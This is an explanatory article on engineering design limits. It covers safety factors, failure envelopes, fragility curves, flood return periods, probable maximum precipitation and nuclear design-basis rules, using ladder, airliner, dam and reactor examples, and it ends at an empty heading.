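# Design-basis limits and failure envelopes: how complex systems, from levees to AI, fail under extreme conditions

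## What are a design basis, a safety margin and a failure envelope?

A design basis is the stated set of conditions that engineers design a system to withstand. It may be a flood of a certain height for a levee, an earthquake of a certain strength for a nuclear power station, or the hardest pull-up and worst gust that an airliner's makers expect it to meet. Engineers have to choose a limit because no one can build for every condition that nature, users or enemies might produce. Conditions more severe than the design basis, or of a kind it left out, are called "beyond design basis". Much of the engineering study of disasters concerns these conditions, and a standard case is the failure of the New Orleans levees in Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The vocabulary has also spread to software. Makers of driverless cars, for example, specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which they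 intend an automated system to operate.

A design basis, a safety margin and a failure envelope are different quantities, though people use the terms interchangeably in ordinary speech. Some serious mistakes come from confusing them.

### One ladder, one load

SpaceRef's example of a stepladder illustrates most of these terms. The load, which engineers also call the demand, is whatever a system must withstand, in this case the weight of the person on the ladder. The capacity is the greatest load the ladder can actually withstand, which may differ from what its designer calculated. SpaceRef advises designers to plan for a weight that covers, say, 95% of people, rather than for the heaviest person in the world. They should then print that weight on a sticker and build the ladder stronger than the sticker requires.

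Suppose the sticker gives a limit of 120 kg and the designer calculates that the ladder will collapse at 180 kg. The factor of safety is the calculated capacity divided by the design load, which here is 180/120, or 1.5. The safety margin is the difference between the expected or permitted load and the load at which failure occurs. If the calculation is right, a 120 kg user has a margin of 60 kg and an 80 kg user has a margin of 100 kg, though the factor of safety is the same for both. If the ladder actually collapses at a different load, both margins change but the calculated factor is still 1.5.

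A system fails when it no longer meets a stated requirement, and the condition past which this happens is called a limit state. A single object can have several limit states. The ladder's treads, for example, might bend permanently at 150 kg, well before anything collapses. The ladder would still meet a requirement to hold a person up, but it would fail a requirement to stand level afterwards.

Whether a system reaches either limit state does not determine whether anyone gets hurt. A system fails when it stops doing what its specification requires, but harm depends on what is around it at the time. A ladder can collapse, and so fail completely, in a testing laboratory without injuring anyone. People can also be hurt when a system works as designed, as when an airliner's wing withstands a violent gust that throws unbelted passengers against the ceiling.

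### From a breaking point to a boundary

Weight is not the only thing that brings people down from ladders. They also lean. Let the ladder's feet stand a distance b either side of its centre line, let the ladder have mass w and the user mass W, and let the user's centre of gravity move sideways by a distance x. Once x exceeds b, the user's weight starts to turn the ladder about the feet on that side, and only the ladder's own weight holds it down. It tips when

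W(x − b) > wb, that is, when x > b(1 + w/W).

An 8 kg ladder with feet 50 cm apart tips over when an 80 kg user's centre of mass moves more than 27.5 cm sideways from the ladder's centre line. The limit is 26.7 cm for a 120 kg user and 30 cm for a 40 kg child.

On a graph with weight on one axis and sideways reach on the other, the combinations that the ladder withstands fill a region with two edges. The ladder collapses at one edge, a straight line at 180 kg, and tips at the other, a gently falling curve. Together these edges form the failure envelope, the boundary between the combinations of relevant conditions that a system withstands and those that make it fail. An 80 kg user who reaches out 30 cm is outside the envelope at only two thirds of the weight on the sticker, because the sticker's limit, though accurate, covers weight and not reach.

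A wet floor adds a third axis, a slope a fourth, and ten years of wear a fifth. Nobody can draw an envelope with five axes, but engineers can still define it mathematically. For each limit state, they write a function g, equal to capacity minus load, that depends on all the conditions. The system exceeds that limit state where g is below zero. The failure envelope is the boundary formed by whichever limit state the system reaches first in each direction.

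### Four regions that people confuse

Each axis involves four separate things. For the ladder's weight axis, they are normal operation (most users weigh between 50 and 100 kg), the design basis (anything up to 120 kg), the calculated capacity (180 kg) and the real capacity, which no one knows until a ladder breaks. People who confuse them usually mistake the edge of the design basis for the real capacity.

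A system can fail within its design basis because the designer miscalculated, because the builder departed from the drawings, or because a condition that the design basis left out occurred together with ones it includes. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, three engineers who worked on structures for NASA, argue in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that the factor of safety in aerospace does not cover all of these problems. They say it is meant to cover occasional loads above the expected maximum, the extra bending those loads produce, and parts that are thinner than the stress analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover errors in the analysis, poor design, ordinary variation in the strength of the metal, or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes and missing components. They report that competent, experienced analysts have told them it does.

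This rule is sensible for designers because it stops several departments from each relying on the same surplus. The surplus still physically exists, so a wing with a badly drilled hole may well hold, but it will have less strength left to withstand a storm.

Going beyond the design basis does not make failure certain. Zipay and colleagues describe TWA Flight 841, a Boeing 727 that rolled into a spiral dive over Michigan in April 1979, dropped about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and exceeded its airframe's speed limit. The plane lost a slat from its right wing and suffered substantial structural damage, but it landed in Detroit with all 89 people alive. By contrast, BOAC Flight 911, a Boeing 707, broke up in the air near Gotemba, Japan, in 1966 after it met a gust far above its design limit.

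### What the law requires of an airliner

US regulations for large airliners quantify these regions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines limit loads as the maximum loads expected in service, so the limit load corresponds to the 120 kg on the sticker. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, which is 1.5 unless another provision specifies otherwise.

Each of the two loads has its own limit state. Up to limit load, the structure must not suffer detrimental permanent deformation or bend far enough to interfere with safe operation. At ultimate load, it must hold for at least three seconds without failure. A wing that stays bent after a load of 1.4 times the limit therefore complies, though airlines would repair it before flying it again. Manufacturers may prove strength by calculation alone only if experience has shown calculation to be reliable for that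 type of structure. The FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, a later rule from the US aviation regulator, clarified how far a strength test must go when the regulator requires one.

The safety factor of 1.5 came from experience rather than a derivation, so it does not imply any particular probability of failure. Zipay and colleagues trace it to the US Air Corps, whose aircraft in the 1920s had a nominal factor of 2.0. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then engineers had noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were flying safely.

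### The flight envelope

Aircraft engineers also draw load limits as a boundary on a graph. The load factor, n, is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. It is 1 in level flight and may reach 2 or more in a hard pull-up. Engineers plot n against airspeed in a V-n diagram, also called a flight envelope. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.333 Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002) and EASA's European rules in *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions* (2016) both require the structure to be strong enough at every combination of speed and load factor on and within the boundary.

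The boundary has four sides, and they come from different places.

On the left, the limit is aerodynamic. Maximum lift grows with the square of speed and equals the weight at the stalling speed Vs, so at any speed V the wing can produce a load factor of at most (V/Vs)². If the pilot pulls harder, the wing stalls and the load drops.

The top of an aircraft's flight envelope, its limit load factor, is a choice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), this factor must be at least 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds. It can never be less than 2.5 and need not exceed 3.8. The formula gives 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so the minimum is 2.5 for any heavier aircraft.

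The right-hand boundary is the design dive speed. EASA usually requires the design cruising speed to be no more than 0.8 times the dive speed. A manufacturer can justify a smaller gap by calculating how much speed the aircraft gains if, after an upset at cruising speed, it flies for 20 seconds along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one and the pilot then pulls out at 1.5 g.

The bottom covers downward loads. The limit there is at least −1.0 up to cruising speed, then shrinks linearly to zero at the dive speed.

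A hypothetical airliner stalls at 150 knots and has a design cruising speed of 350 knots and a dive speed of 440 knots. The middle column below uses the simple square law, which overstates lift at high speed.

| Airspeed (knots) | Load factor the wing could produce | Limit load factor in the design basis |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 237 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
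| 440 | 8.6 | 2.5 |

The stall protects the wing from a simple pull-up only below 237 knots, and at higher speeds the wing has no aerodynamic protection. From about 290 knots upward, this wing can generate its ultimate load, a load factor of 3.75, so a pilot with enough control authority could break it. Manufacturers can limit the load instead of adding strength, because EASA accepts lower load factors where the aircraft's design makes it impossible to exceed them in flight.

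The V-n diagram maps the design basis. The failure envelope lies somewhere outside its top and right-hand edges, and the diagram does not show where. In February 1985 a Boeing 747SP, China Airlines Flight 006, fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes off California, and according to Zipay and colleagues those on board experienced as much as 5 g. That is twice the minimum limit factor and a third above the ultimate one, yet the captain levelled out and regained control. (Load factor is a ratio to weight, and an aircraft near the end of a Pacific crossing has burned much of its fuel, so 5 g strained this wing less than it would have just after take-off.)

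The diagram also has only two axes, speed and load factor. eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*, current to July 2026, has separate sections for many other conditions, including rolling, yawing, engine failure, cabin pressure, one-gear landings and lightning. In 1991 a thrust reverser, a device for braking on the runway, accidentally deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand. The aircraft disintegrated and all 223 people on board died. Nobody could have predicted the accident from the aircraft's speed and load factor beforehand.

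### Two wings

Manufacturers do find out where real capacity lies, at least at one point on the boundary, by bending a wing until it breaks.

In 1995, Boeing loaded a 777 wing until it broke. Boeing's caption to the film of the test, *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*, gives the breaking point as 154% of the maximum expected load. The company's publicity material is not wholly reliable on the details. The same caption gives the required holding time as four seconds, but the regulation requires three. Another caption, *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*, describes a test of whether the structure could withstand more than twice its design limit load, which is hard to reconcile with a wing that broke at 154%. The 154% figure fits better with *777 Quality Information*, where Boeing claims only that the tests validated the structure at 150%.

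Airbus tested the A380 wing in Toulouse on 14 February 2006. The wing passed limit load and ruptured between the two engines when its tip had risen 24.3 feet. An Airbus spokeswoman said the load was 1.45 times the limit, 3.3% short of the target, according to the Associated Press' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). The company's head of engineering put it between 1.45 and 1.5, according to HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests*. The two figures people usually compare, 154% and 145%, therefore both come from the manufacturers.

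The 777 wing exceeded the requirement by 2.7% and the A380 wing fell short of it by 3.3%. That small physical difference legally separated a pass from a failure, though both wings carried well over 40% more than the largest load expected in service. A much stronger wing is not obviously better, because surplus strength adds weight that the aircraft carries on every flight. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) suggested that saving weight on the A380 may have left no margin for error in the test.

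"Margin" has a narrower meaning there than the one defined above. Stress engineers calculate a "margin of safety" for each part, which is the fraction by which its strength exceeds the requirement, with the factor of safety already included. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains that each margin applies to one load condition, one location and one mode of failure. A part with a margin of zero can still carry 1.5 times its limit load.

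Airbus did not repeat the test. Flight International reported that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company EADS, told reporters there was already enough evidence "to prove that the wing is good". Kingsley-Jones reported in FlightGlobal that engineers strengthened aircraft on the production line while they worked on a permanent solution. The decision not to repeat the test rested on the calculations, which AIN said had estimated the point of failure to within 3%. A test that falls slightly short can still be good evidence about the design if the engineers understand why the wing broke where it did.

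### When nobody knows the breaking point

Each company broke only one test airframe. A second A380 specimen built from the same drawings might have failed at 1.41 or 1.50 instead of 1.45, and nobody measured how much strength varies between specimens. Most structures, such as city levees, are never deliberately broken to measure their strength, so they lack even one such result.

Engineers deal with this by giving up the single breaking point. A fragility curve plots the probability of failure against the size of the load. It starts near zero, climbs through 50% at the median capacity and levels off near 100%. One common version is

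P(failure at load s) = Φ( ln(s/m) / β ),

where m is the median capacity, β measures the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that turns a distance from the median into a probability.

In the ladder example, the median capacity might be 180 kg. If a careful factory's ladders have a β of 0.10, about two thirds of them break between 163 and 199 kg. If a careless factory's ladders have a β of 0.25, about two thirds break between 140 and 231 kg.

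| Load | Chance of collapse, careful factory | Chance of collapse, careless factory |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg (the sticker) | about 1 in 40,000 | 5% |
| 150 kg | 3% | 23% |
| 180 kg | 50% | 50% |
| 210 kg | 94% | 73% |

Both factories can truthfully advertise a factor of safety of 1.5. At the rated load, which is inside the design basis, the careless factory's ladders are about two thousand times as likely to collapse as the other factory's. At 210 kg, far outside the design basis, more than a quarter of the careless factory's ladders still hold. The figure of 1 in 40,000 is somewhat doubtful, because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve in a region where nobody has broken enough ladders to check.

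A fragility curve gives the probability of failure if a given load occurs. To get the overall probability, an analyst multiplies each point on the curve by the probability of that load and adds up the results. Engineers estimate the probabilities of extreme loads separately, often expressing them as return periods, and those estimates have their own problems. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, describe the same idea as two distributions, one for loads and one for strengths, and expect failures where they overlap. The method they discuss keeps the convenience of fixed factors, but engineers set those factors through calibration studies on loads and strengths instead of using a traditional number such as 1.5.

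The curve can describe variation among many objects or uncertainty about a single one, and published curves do not always make clear which. For a factory's output, it describes variation, so 5% of the careless factory's ladders will collapse under 120 kg. A particular levee has only one capacity on a given day, so a 5% chance of failure at a given water level reflects how little the engineers know about its soil. A few more borings could move that figure to nearly 0% or 100% without changing the levee.

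## How do engineers choose the conditions to design for?

A fragility curve shows how likely a levee is to fail at each water level, but someone still has to decide how much water it should hold back. Engineers can take the worst event on record and add a margin, choose a load by its yearly probability, or estimate the largest load that is physically possible. These methods can produce very different design loads for the same site, and many rules combine them.

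### The worst event on record

In the US, General Design Criterion 2 requires designers of nuclear power stations to consider the most severe natural phenomena in the historical reports for a site and its surroundings. They must also add enough margin to allow for the limited accuracy, quantity and time span of the data.

Designing for the worst event on record is attractive mainly because nobody can dismiss a real event as the product of someone's model. But short records tend to contain mild extremes. If a river's highest levels in different years are independent and the climate is steady, each year is equally likely to have the highest level, so the chance that the next m years will break the record set in the previous n years is m/(n + m). A levee built to the highest flood in a 100-year record therefore has a one in three chance of meeting a higher flood if it stands for 50 years.

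That result holds for any river, but engineers can't use it to predict how much higher the next record will be, and the margin depends on that. The excess can be large. The 2011 tsunami at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear station reached about 14 metres, against a design height of 5.7 metres, according to Liu (2025) in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*.

### A load with a chosen return period

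The return period of a load is one divided by the yearly probability that something exceeds it. A river has a 1% chance of rising above its 100-year flood level in any one year. The name misleads people into expecting one such flood per century, at decent intervals. The chance of avoiding a T-year event is 1 − 1/T in one year and (1 − 1/T)^n in n years, so the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n.

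For a 100-year flood and a 30-year mortgage, this is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%.

| Return period | Chance in 30 years | Chance in 60 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 26% | 45% | 63% |
| 500 years | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| 1,000 years | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 10,000 years | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |

Designers can also start with an acceptable risk and calculate the return period from it. If an owner will accept a 1% chance of exceeding the design load during a 60-year life, that load needs a return period of about 6,000 years.

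A return period, unlike "the worst on record", lets engineers compare floods with winds or earthquakes on one scale. Whoever sets the standard must also state a probability. But the formula assumes that years are independent and the yearly probability stays the same. If a warming climate raised the yearly chance of today's 100-year flood steadily from 1% to 2% over 30 years, the chance of at least one such flood in that time would be about 36% instead of 26%.

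### Going beyond the largest observation

A designer who wants the 10,000-year flood usually has a few decades of measurements, or a century or two at best. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to extrapolate. Averages of many independent readings tend towards a bell curve, almost whatever the readings are. Maxima of many readings also tend towards a known family of curves, under fairly broad conditions. An analyst therefore takes the highest reading from each year, finds the member of the family that fits those yearly maxima best, and reads off the level for the desired return period:

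z(T) = μ + (σ/ξ) × [ (−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1 ].

Here μ locates a typical yearly maximum, σ measures the spread from year to year, and ξ controls how fast the extremes grow. If ξ is negative, the levels approach a ceiling at μ − σ/ξ. If it is zero or positive, they have no ceiling. (At zero the formula reduces to μ − σ ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)).)

Take an imaginary coast where μ is 3 metres and σ is 0.5 metres.

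| Return period | Water level if ξ = −0.1 | Water level if ξ = 0 | Water level if ξ = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 4.6 m | 5.0 m | 5.4 m |
| 100 years | 4.8 m | 5.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 10,000 years | 6.0 m | 7.6 m | 10.6 m |
| Ceiling | 8.0 m | none | none |

Fifty years of readings are usually too few to distinguish between these three values of ξ. The 50-year levels differ by less than a metre, but the 10,000-year levels differ by more than four, and one column has an upper limit of 8 metres on sea level. The extrapolation also assumes that the same processes cause ordinary and extreme floods. Where winter storms produce most yearly maxima but rare hurricanes produce the highest, a curve fitted to a short record may describe only the winter storms.

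### Can anyone know the worst possible rain?

If nature did impose a ceiling, and engineers could calculate it, they could design for that and forget about return periods. American dam builders have tried to do this for more than 75 years. They use probable maximum precipitation, which the US weather agency NOAA has defined as, in theory, the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, area, place and time of year. (The Standard Project Hurricane, which army engineers used for the New Orleans levees, was a milder relative: a severe storm reasonably characteristic of the region.)

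To make the estimate, analysts start with a catalogue of extreme storms and decide which could have happened over the site, a step they call transposition. They multiply each storm's rainfall by the ratio of the maximum water vapour the air could have held to the amount it actually held. In mountains, they apply another ratio to account for terrain. They use the results to set an upper bound on rainfall at the site.

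One storm in the catalogue dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942. If the air had held 40 mm of water and could have held at most 48 mm (both figures are invented), the analyst would multiply the rainfall by 48/40, or 1.2, to get 936 mm. If 100-year rainfall at the new site were 10% lower than at Smethport, the analyst would then multiply by a terrain ratio of 0.9 to get 842 mm.

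A National Academies committee reviewed this method in *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024). It found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound, and noted that real storms have exceeded past estimates of the maximum.

The steps in the calculation are little better supported. The measurement at Smethport came from a mason jar, and another world record, from D'Hanis in Texas, came from a cattle trough. Using such containers at Smethport was reasonable because the area had no conventional rain gauges, and surveyors collected more than 400 such readings there. But the catalogue has gaps, and nobody knows what is missing. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on analysts' judgement about how far to move the Smethport storm. The committee called the moisture ratio a plausible engineering safety factor without a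 solid scientific foundation.

In practice, probable maximum precipitation is therefore the worst storm recorded across a wider region, plus a margin. That may still be a good way to size a dam. The National Academies call it a successful standard because failures from floods beyond the design criteria are extremely rare.

That success cannot show that rainfall has an upper limit. The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in this way each year, about two would fail every year. Such failures are rarer than that, which suggests that most of these dams are safer. But if the chance were one in a million, there would be about one failure every 60 years, and a few decades of experience would hardly be enough to tell whether rainfall has an absolute limit.

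The committee recommended that agencies keep the term "probable maximum precipitation" but redefine it as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in a year, "for a specified climate period". It roughly estimated that current values have yearly exceedance probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, a very wide range for a single design standard. The new definition would give the value a stated probability and allow it to change with the climate.

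In the near term, the committee wants better storm catalogues and adjustments for warming. Over the next decade, it wants analysts to repeatedly run climate models detailed enough to reproduce individual storms, and count how often extreme rain occurs. These models would simulate far more years of rainfall than any gauge has recorded, but their results depend on approximations of cloud physics and turbulence, which more computing power alone will not fix. The approximations cause the most difficulty for short, local storms, which matter for dams with small catchments. Half of the high-hazard dams have catchments smaller than 20 square kilometres.

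National updates stopped in 1999, and some regions have had none for more than 60 years. US law, as reproduced by FindLaw, directs NOAA to consult users on a plan for new estimates within six years of the committee's report and at least every ten years after that.

### What a nuclear station must withstand

Nuclear engineers must also consider loads from inside the plant. A design-basis accident, such as the break of a large coolant pipe, is one that designers assume will happen and must show the plant can handle. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. In *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the analysis assumes that one component of the safety systems fails at random and that equipment outside those systems doesn't help. Analysts also commonly assume that operators take no action in the control room for 30 minutes and none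 elsewhere on the plant for 60.

Designers cannot do this for every conceivable accident, so the British guide lets them exclude internal faults that start less often than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards such as earthquakes, the cut-off is once in 10,000 years because, according to ONR, the data cannot support estimates for rarer events. To compensate, ONR asks for a conservative estimate of the 10,000-year event.

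Designers must also consider what happens if a safety system fails after a fault. For plants with serious hazards, the guide typically excludes sequences expected less than once in 10 million years. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100 years and the safety system has several identical pumps. One shared defect could disable all the pumps, and this kind of failure, called a common-cause failure, limits how reliable the system can be. Under the guide, designers can claim no better than one such failure in 100,000 demands, and even 1 in 10,000 is challenging to justify. At 1 in 10,000, the fault and the failure would coincide once in a million years, which is ten times as often as the guide's cutoff, so the station needs a second safety system of a different kind.

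Besides excluding events that are too infrequent, designers may exclude an event because no practicable measure would protect against its consequences. The complete rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel is one example. Designers who leave it out must make an especially demanding case that the vessel will not break.

With a cut-off of once in 100,000 years, a fault expected once in 90,000 years gets full design-basis analysis and one expected once in 110,000 years may not, even though estimates of such low frequencies are too uncertain to support the distinction. ONR therefore treats the cut-off as approximate and tells inspectors to look for cliff edges near it, where a small change in an assumption would make the outcome disproportionately worse.

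Designers also analyse some accidents that are more severe than the design-basis accidents, or that involve additional failures, to find practicable improvements. These are called design extension conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency divides them into those without significant damage to the fuel and those in which the core melts. Analysts may use more realistic assumptions for them than for design-basis accidents, and designers use the results to plan equipment and procedures. According to Liu, Canada sets the boundary of the design basis at 1 in 100,000 per year and divides what lies beyond it into design extension conditions and conditions that designers claim to have "practically eliminated".

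### American rules in 2025 and 2026

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required analysis of design-basis events without setting a general numerical threshold for choosing them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and adopt thresholds that focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks".

Part 53, an optional licensing route that the NRC completed in March 2026, took effect on 29 April (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). It limits the radiation dose at the plant's boundaries after a design-basis accident to 25 rem (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). For other accidents, applicants must use overall measures of risk that the NRC finds acceptable.

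A larger change is still only a proposal. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the agency issued in July 2026, would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events in the older rules that most reactors use. The definitions would bind future applicants, while existing licence holders could choose to adopt them. The accompanying draft guide contains the numbers, which ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, sets out:

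- Events that start at least once in 10,000 years belong to the design basis, and designers analyse them with the traditional pessimistic methods.
- Events that start between once in 10,000 and once in a million years are beyond design basis, and designers may analyse them realistically and count on ordinary equipment that the event leaves working.
- Rarer events are "non-credible", and designers need not evaluate them unless another regulation requires it.

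The American threshold for internal faults looks ten times laxer than the British one, partly because the two are applied to different estimates of a fault's frequency. ONR uses a best estimate, whereas the American guide uses the upper end of the uncertainty range, the value that analysts are 95% confident the true frequency does not exceed. A fault with a central estimate of once in 33,000 years falls outside the proposed American design basis if the upper value is three times the central one, but inside if it is ten times. A poorly understood fault thus gets more protection than a well understood one with the same central estimate, which seems right.

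The proposal would also let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria, including the one on natural phenomena, by justifying the change in their application instead of seeking a formal exemption. ACRS supported the package in general terms but suggested that limits on consequences should accompany the limits on frequency. It also questioned the draft guide's premise that compliance with the older rules automatically gives a plant adequate layers of protection. Those rules grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors, and the committee saw a need for a separate assessment when a reactor has a novel coolant and little operating history.

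That objection also matters for the thresholds, because a cut-off of once in a million years is only as reliable as the evidence that an event is that rare, and new designs have the least evidence. According to a forum summary, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), the comment period ran to 31 August and a final rule should follow in December.

### A factor of safety is not a probability

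Once engineers have chosen a design load, they usually multiply it by a factor of safety. As with the two ladder factories, the same factor can result in very different chances of failure. Load varies as well as capacity, and the chance of failure is easy to calculate if both follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale).

Let the load be the greatest that a structure meets in its lifetime, and let F be the median capacity divided by the median load. Then

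P(failure) = Φ( −ln F / √(β_L² + β_C²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before, and β_L and β_C measure the spread of load and capacity. Engineers usually state a spread as a coefficient of variation, V, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The two are related by β² = ln(1 + V²), so they are nearly equal when V is small.

Suppose F is 1.3, and V is 0.3 for the load and 0.2 for the capacity. The square root is then 0.354. Since ln 1.3 is 0.262, the median structure is 0.74 standard deviations from failure, and the probability of failure is about 23%. If V is instead 0.1 for the load and 0.05 for the capacity, the square root is 0.112 and the probability of failure is about 1%.

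The next table shows the median factor that each structure needs for a given chance of failure.

| Chance of failure in the lifetime | Factor needed if V is 0.3 and 0.2 | Factor needed if V is 0.1 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

Real designs are usually safer than a median factor of 1.3 suggests, because engineers measure the factor from a design load well above the median. But the same factor can still leave two structures with very different chances of failure. If each structure's design load has a 5% chance of being exceeded during its lifetime, a factor of 1.3 gives the more variable structure a 1.8% chance of failure and the other a chance of about 1 in 15,000.

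### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Engineers can calculate what a given level of protection requires, but choosing that level is a political decision, because the people who pay for a stronger dam are often not those who live below it. The National Academies committee called the choice of probability for extreme rainfall a "challenging societal question". It said society would probably not accept two catastrophic dam failures a year, and asked federal and state agencies to agree on guidance with the association of state dam safety officials.

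British nuclear law leaves more to the operator, who must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and justify the result. Inspectors use numerical targets as a starting point for judgement, so meeting a target does not automatically satisfy them.

Regulators can also stop requiring engineers to design for a hazard that still exists. Since 2009, US rules have required applicants for new reactors to show that the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact if a large airliner hit the plant. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that the rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. Some members of the public objected that plants would no longer have adequate protection. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, replied that the agency had always regarded the rule as an enhancement and that its benefit no longer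 justified its cost, partly because aviation security has improved. Any decision about the rule has to rest on judgement, because nobody has useful data on how often deliberate attacks on reactors occur.

If the aim is an acceptable risk, it seems natural to design directly for a probability of failure instead of using safety factors. This would spread protection more evenly, because a uniform factor makes some structures needlessly heavy and leaves others weak, without showing which. Probabilistic design also shows how much better information would help. In the table above, if the reduction in spread comes from better measurement of load and capacity, that measurement lowers the factor needed for a 1 in 10,000 risk from 3.7 to 1.5. The calibrated factors that Larsen and Raju discuss capture part of this benefit and remain simple to use.

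The main objection to probabilistic design is that it relies on the tails of the distributions, where nobody has the data to check the curve. The calculated probability also includes only the causes of failure that the analyst thought of, and a designer who narrowly misses a target can revise uncertain inputs to meet it. Checking a probabilistic analysis may take a team of specialists, while a single reviewer can check a safety factor of 1.5 with a pocket calculator.

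ONR asks for both kinds of analysis and does not let success in one excuse failure in the other. That position is more convincing for dams and reactors, where the loads that matter are rarer than anything in the record. The owner of a dam has only one dam and perhaps a century of rainfall readings. Full replacement makes better sense for mass-produced parts under well-measured loads, such as ladders, because a factory can break a thousand of them to find out how much their strength varies.

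## Must every system fail under sufficiently extreme conditions?

However engineers choose a design load, something worse usually remains possible. This suggests a short argument that any system can fail:

1. Every system has a finite capacity.
2. Some possible load exceeds that capacity.
3. Therefore some possible condition makes the system fail.

The fact that some extreme condition would make a system fail does not mean that the condition will eventually occur or that the failure will be catastrophic, though people often conclude both. Whether the condition will occur depends on how its probability changes over time, and whether the failure is catastrophic depends on what the system can release and what is nearby.

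### Loads with a ceiling

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because loads can be finite too. Nobody has shown that rainfall has an upper limit, but designers can limit some loads themselves. A sealed 200-litre tank that drains into an empty 300-litre sump cannot overfill it. A chip that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester can check every sum.

Someone can still leave a hose running into the sump or hit the chip with a hammer. The argument holds if "condition" covers everything that could physically happen, but then it applies to any object, even a teaspoon, and doesn't help an engineer decide which conditions to worry about. It also depends on the wording of the requirement. If the specification requires correct sums only between 0 and 70°C, a chip that melts in a house fire has stopped working without breaching it.

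### Failure without catastrophe

Some systems can fail completely without releasing anything dangerous. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) contrasts plants that make toxic chemicals with those that make teddy bears. A breakdown at the toy factory may ruin its owner, but it cannot poison people nearby, however complicated the machinery is. Designers can sometimes make a dangerous plant safer in the same way, by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one.

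Other systems contain a hazard but have a safe state to fall back on. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because sailors can use that authority only to move towards safety, and because there is little other traffic around a carrier. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a perpendicular runway. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and whether a fallback state is safe depends on the surroundings as well as the system.

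### When does failure become certain?

Let pₙ be the chance that a system fails in year n, given that it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving N years is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

If a system has a constant 1% chance of failing each year, the same as the yearly chance of a 100-year flood, it has a 63% chance of failing within a century and a 99.996% chance within a thousand years. For any constant yearly chance above zero, the chance of failure approaches certainty as the period gets longer.

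Now suppose the yearly chance of failure starts at 1% and falls by 5% each year, to 0.95%, then 0.9025%, and so on. The yearly chances add up to 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. For small p, 1 − p is nearly e^(−p), so the chance of never failing is about e^(−0.2), or 82%. The system will probably never fail, even though there is some risk every year. In general, if no single year's chance is 100%, eventual failure is certain only when the yearly chances add up to infinity.

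That can happen even when the risk keeps shrinking. In the last row below, the chance is 1% in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third, and so on.

| Yearly chance of failure | Failure within 100 years | Failure within 1,000 years | Failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 63% | 99.996% | certain |
| 1%, falling by 5% a year | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 7% | certain |

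The system in the last row is certain to fail eventually, but its cumulative chance of failure takes nearly 300 million years to exceed that of the system in the row above. A proof that a system must eventually fail can therefore be useless for choosing between two designs.

The 82% also depends on improvement never stopping. If it stopped after 50 years, the yearly chance of failure would stay at about 1 in 1,300. Eventual failure would again be certain, and a system that had survived those 50 years would have a 54% chance of failing in the next thousand. Most real systems are retired long before that, so the chance that they fail within a stated lifetime matters more than the chance that they ever fail.

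### Bode's integral

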